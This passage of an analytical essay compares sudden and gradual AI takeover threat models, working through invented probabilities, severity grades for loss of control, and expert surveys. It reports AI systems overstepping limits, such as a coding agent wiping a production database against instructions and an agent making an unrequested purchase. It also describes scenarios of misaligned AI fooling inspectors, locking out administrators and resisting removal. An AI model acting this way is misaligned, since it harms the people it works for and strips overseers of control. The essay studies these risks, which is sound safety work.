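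The slow scenarios also require that patches for misbehaviour work well enough at first to win people's trust, then fail on more capable systems. If patches always worked, there would be no catastrophe, and if they never worked, a string of early accidents would probably put people off using the systems. This pattern may not be much of a coincidence, since repeated patches can themselves teach systems to fool the inspectors. It is still an extra condition, and a fast takeover doesn't need it because nobody has time to try a patch.

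There are historical precedents for both restraint and recklessness. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though several have fought wars in which one might have given them a temporary advantage. Ngo expects that a threat of unprecedented harm would bring unprecedented support for stopping it. Carlsmith finds climate change a sobering comparison. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at the highest levels by the late 1960s, and the problem is still getting worse.

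Whether nuclear weapons or coal is the better precedent depends on how soon the harm follows the profit and who suffers it. Leaders who start a nuclear war may be dead within hours. A company that trusts its AI too much might profit for years while other people are harmed, which is more like burning coal. It is therefore reasonable to assume strong competitive pressure, but anyone who doubts that assumption has a reason to doubt the slow scenarios, regardless of what AI systems understand.

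### What a lower requirement is worth

Some invented numbers show how little a lower awareness requirement might matter. Suppose that over some period there is a 70% chance that a misaligned AI acquires the global awareness it needs for a sudden takeover, and a 3% chance that everything else then falls into place. The chance of a sudden takeover is

0.7 × 0.03 = 0.021.

A gradual route needs only local awareness, which is 95% likely. But it also needs enough competitive pressure to keep institutions handing over work, which has a 20% chance, and people who then fail to respond to one warning after another, which has a 10% chance. The chance of a gradual takeover is

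0.95 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.019.

On these estimates, the gradual route is slightly less likely than a sudden takeover, though it requires much less of the AI. Even if global awareness were certain, the chance of a sudden takeover would rise only to 3%, because lack of awareness is not the main obstacle. If the chance of global awareness were only 5%, the chance of a sudden takeover would be 0.15%, and the gradual route would be nearly 13 times as likely. The argument for the low-awareness threat models was therefore stronger when broad understanding seemed far off than it is in 2026, when AI systems already know a great deal about politics.

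Defining awareness more strictly moves some of the difficulty from one factor to the other without making a takeover less likely. If awareness required predicting how governments would respond to a bid for control, and not just knowing about politics, 70% might be too high and perhaps 20% would be right. But an AI that could predict those responses would also be more likely to win, so the 3% would have to rise. If it rose to 10.5%, the product would still be 0.021.

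The 10% for human failure is a larger source of uncertainty, because it depends on whether people's failures are independent. Suppose ten warnings occur, and people have an 80% chance of mishandling each one. If the failures are independent, people mishandle all ten about 11% of the time. But a government that ignored one warning because it feared a rival will probably still fear that rival when the next warning comes. If a single cause decides every response, people mishandle all ten warnings 80% of the time, and the gradual route's chance rises to about 15%, seven times that of the sudden takeover. People may also learn from each warning, which would lower that chance. In this example, whether people keep failing for the same reason matters much more than whether the AI understands world politics.

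### Starting early and finishing late

"Near term" can refer to when a process starts or when it ends. A process that needs little awareness can start as soon as an office lets a program choose its suppliers, but it may be decades before people lose control as a result. Suppose a state comes to live on AI profits, and the share of its revenue that comes from people falls by three percentage points a year, from 85% in 2026 to 10% in 2051. A sudden takeover that became possible only in 2035 and took six months would start nine years later than this process and end more than 15 years sooner.

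People might lose the ability to turn back well before the process ends. If a tax revolt stops working once people supply less than 40% of the revenue, that point comes in 2041, ten years before the end. People might not notice it at the time. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to tell when people lose control, especially in advance.

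Gradual threat models can also play out quickly. In Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the world becomes unrecognisable in about three years. But change that fast requires AI systems able to rebuild most of an economy, and such systems would probably have much of the understanding that the gradual threat models were supposed not to need.

A slow process can make a sudden one easier, because an AI that already runs factories and drones needs less ability to overpower people than one that starts out on a single server. It is hard to say how much less. Adolf Hitler had almost no resources in 1920 and controlled much of Europe two decades later, even though fighting the whole world would seem to require a large share of its wealth or computing power. He understood German politics very well but badly misjudged the strength of the Soviet Union and the United States. An AI could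 perhaps also use local awareness to reach a position from which even a failed attempt to take control would be disastrous.

### Which harms could come soon

How likely a threat model is also depends on how bad an outcome must be before it counts. Stix and colleagues grade losses of control by their severity and by how hard it is to stop the harm:

- A *deviation* causes some harm, but people can contain it fairly easily.
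- A *bounded* loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- A *strict* loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

They set the threshold between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, a figure adapted from a 2011 US government risk assessment.

Deviations already happen. Stix and colleagues mention a coding AI that wiped a production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. To study more serious cases, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Twelve were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage, and of these, eight were bounded and four strict. In one bounded scenario, an AI locks administrators out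 of critical systems, which severely slows hospitals and ports. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. The counts reflect what writers have imagined in detail, and Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

Further deviations through gradual influence-seeking or ordinary commerce are almost certain, because businesses already use agents that make mistakes like these. A bounded loss by either route is plausible within a few years, because organisations could put such agents in charge of ports or hospital supplies before the agents are dependable. If the advisers to a dozen ministries all failed in the same crisis, the damage could easily pass $1.4 billion, even if none of the advisers understood the cabinet. A strict loss by either route would require people to keep failing for much longer.

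People might see only deviations, or nothing at all, before a sudden takeover causes a strict loss. An overconfident AI with a poor model of the world might instead try to take over and fail, causing a bounded loss. That could happen earlier than a successful takeover, since the AI would need enough ability to do great damage but not enough to succeed.

Gradual disempowerment, the threat model that needs the least awareness, does not fit these grades well. Stix and colleagues leave it out because it is so uncertain, and their method would probably miss it anyway. They use one estimate of economic damage to measure both a scenario's severity and how hard it is to stop, but people could permanently lose their influence while the economy boomed. While people stayed rich, gradual disempowerment might not even count as a deviation.

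### What experts expected

In August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance answered a survey about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. They assumed that such a catastrophe had happened and divided the probability among several scenarios. On average they gave 16% to a takeover by a single superintelligence, 16% to Part II of *What failure looks like* and 18% to Part I. They gave about a quarter to war and deliberate misuse together, and another quarter to other scenarios.

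Respondents gave the two parts of Christiano's story a combined 34%, compared with 16% for the superintelligence scenario. This seems to favour gradual routes, although Part I was easier to satisfy because it only required people to lose *some* influence permanently. The result is little help on the question of awareness, because both parts also involve AI systems that understand the world in detail. Respondents also had to assume a catastrophe, so their answers don't show how likely they thought one was or how soon it might come.

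The respondents also disagreed a great deal. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave an estimate of 70% or more, and the median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. About 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. The survey took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and many respondents might answer differently now.

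More recently, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause catastrophic harm by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming no additional precautions, their estimates averaged 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, which include deception, hacking and political strategy, and about 17% for misalignment. The average was 18.0% for power centralisation, the category closest to the gradual models, though it also covers people and companies that use AI to gain power. The margins of error for dangerous capabilities and power centralisation overlap so much that the survey does not show which is more likely.

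The experts also gave estimates for a scenario in which companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions. Their estimate for catastrophic harm from competition between AI developers and states fell from 16.6% to about 7%, one of the largest drops. If they are right, the competitive pressure that drives the slow scenarios may be relatively easy to reduce, though Saeri and colleagues caution that high estimates have more room to fall. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", and the estimate for it fell less, to about 11%.

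A $100 billion loss would count as bounded in Stix and colleagues' grading, so these estimates are weak evidence about permanent loss of control. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter standard, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Part of the gap may come from who was asked, since specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The *International AI Safety Report* found in January 2025 that some experts considered loss of control implausible and others considered it likely. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still described its likelihood, nature and timing as uncertain.

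### The next few years

The strongest argument that the low-awareness models are more likely in the near term is that they need nothing new to get started, since companies already deploy AI agents for ordinary commercial reasons. Some experts also think the field worries about the wrong thing. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that one survey respondent considered the top misconception to be that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI rather than from slow, accumulating harms to society.

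The best argument for focusing on sudden takeover is that it leaves people little time to correct a mistake. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there are reasonable arguments that misalignment followed by takeover is the default outcome without a concerted effort to prevent it. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly accelerate dramatically before 2030, for instance because AI systems speed up AI research. If so, a process that needs 25 years might never finish, because a much more capable AI would arrive first. Slow processes also leave time for the organised resistance that Jedlička expects.

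Over the next five years, serious but containable harm from systems with only local awareness seems considerably more likely than a successful sudden takeover. Such harm requires fewer new abilities, and people are already deploying these systems where they could cause it. But if people permanently lost control within those five years, a sudden takeover would be the more likely cause, because most gradual processes would still be far from complete. Over 30 years, those processes would have time to finish, and they could well become the greater danger if attempts to respond keep failing because of competitive pressures.
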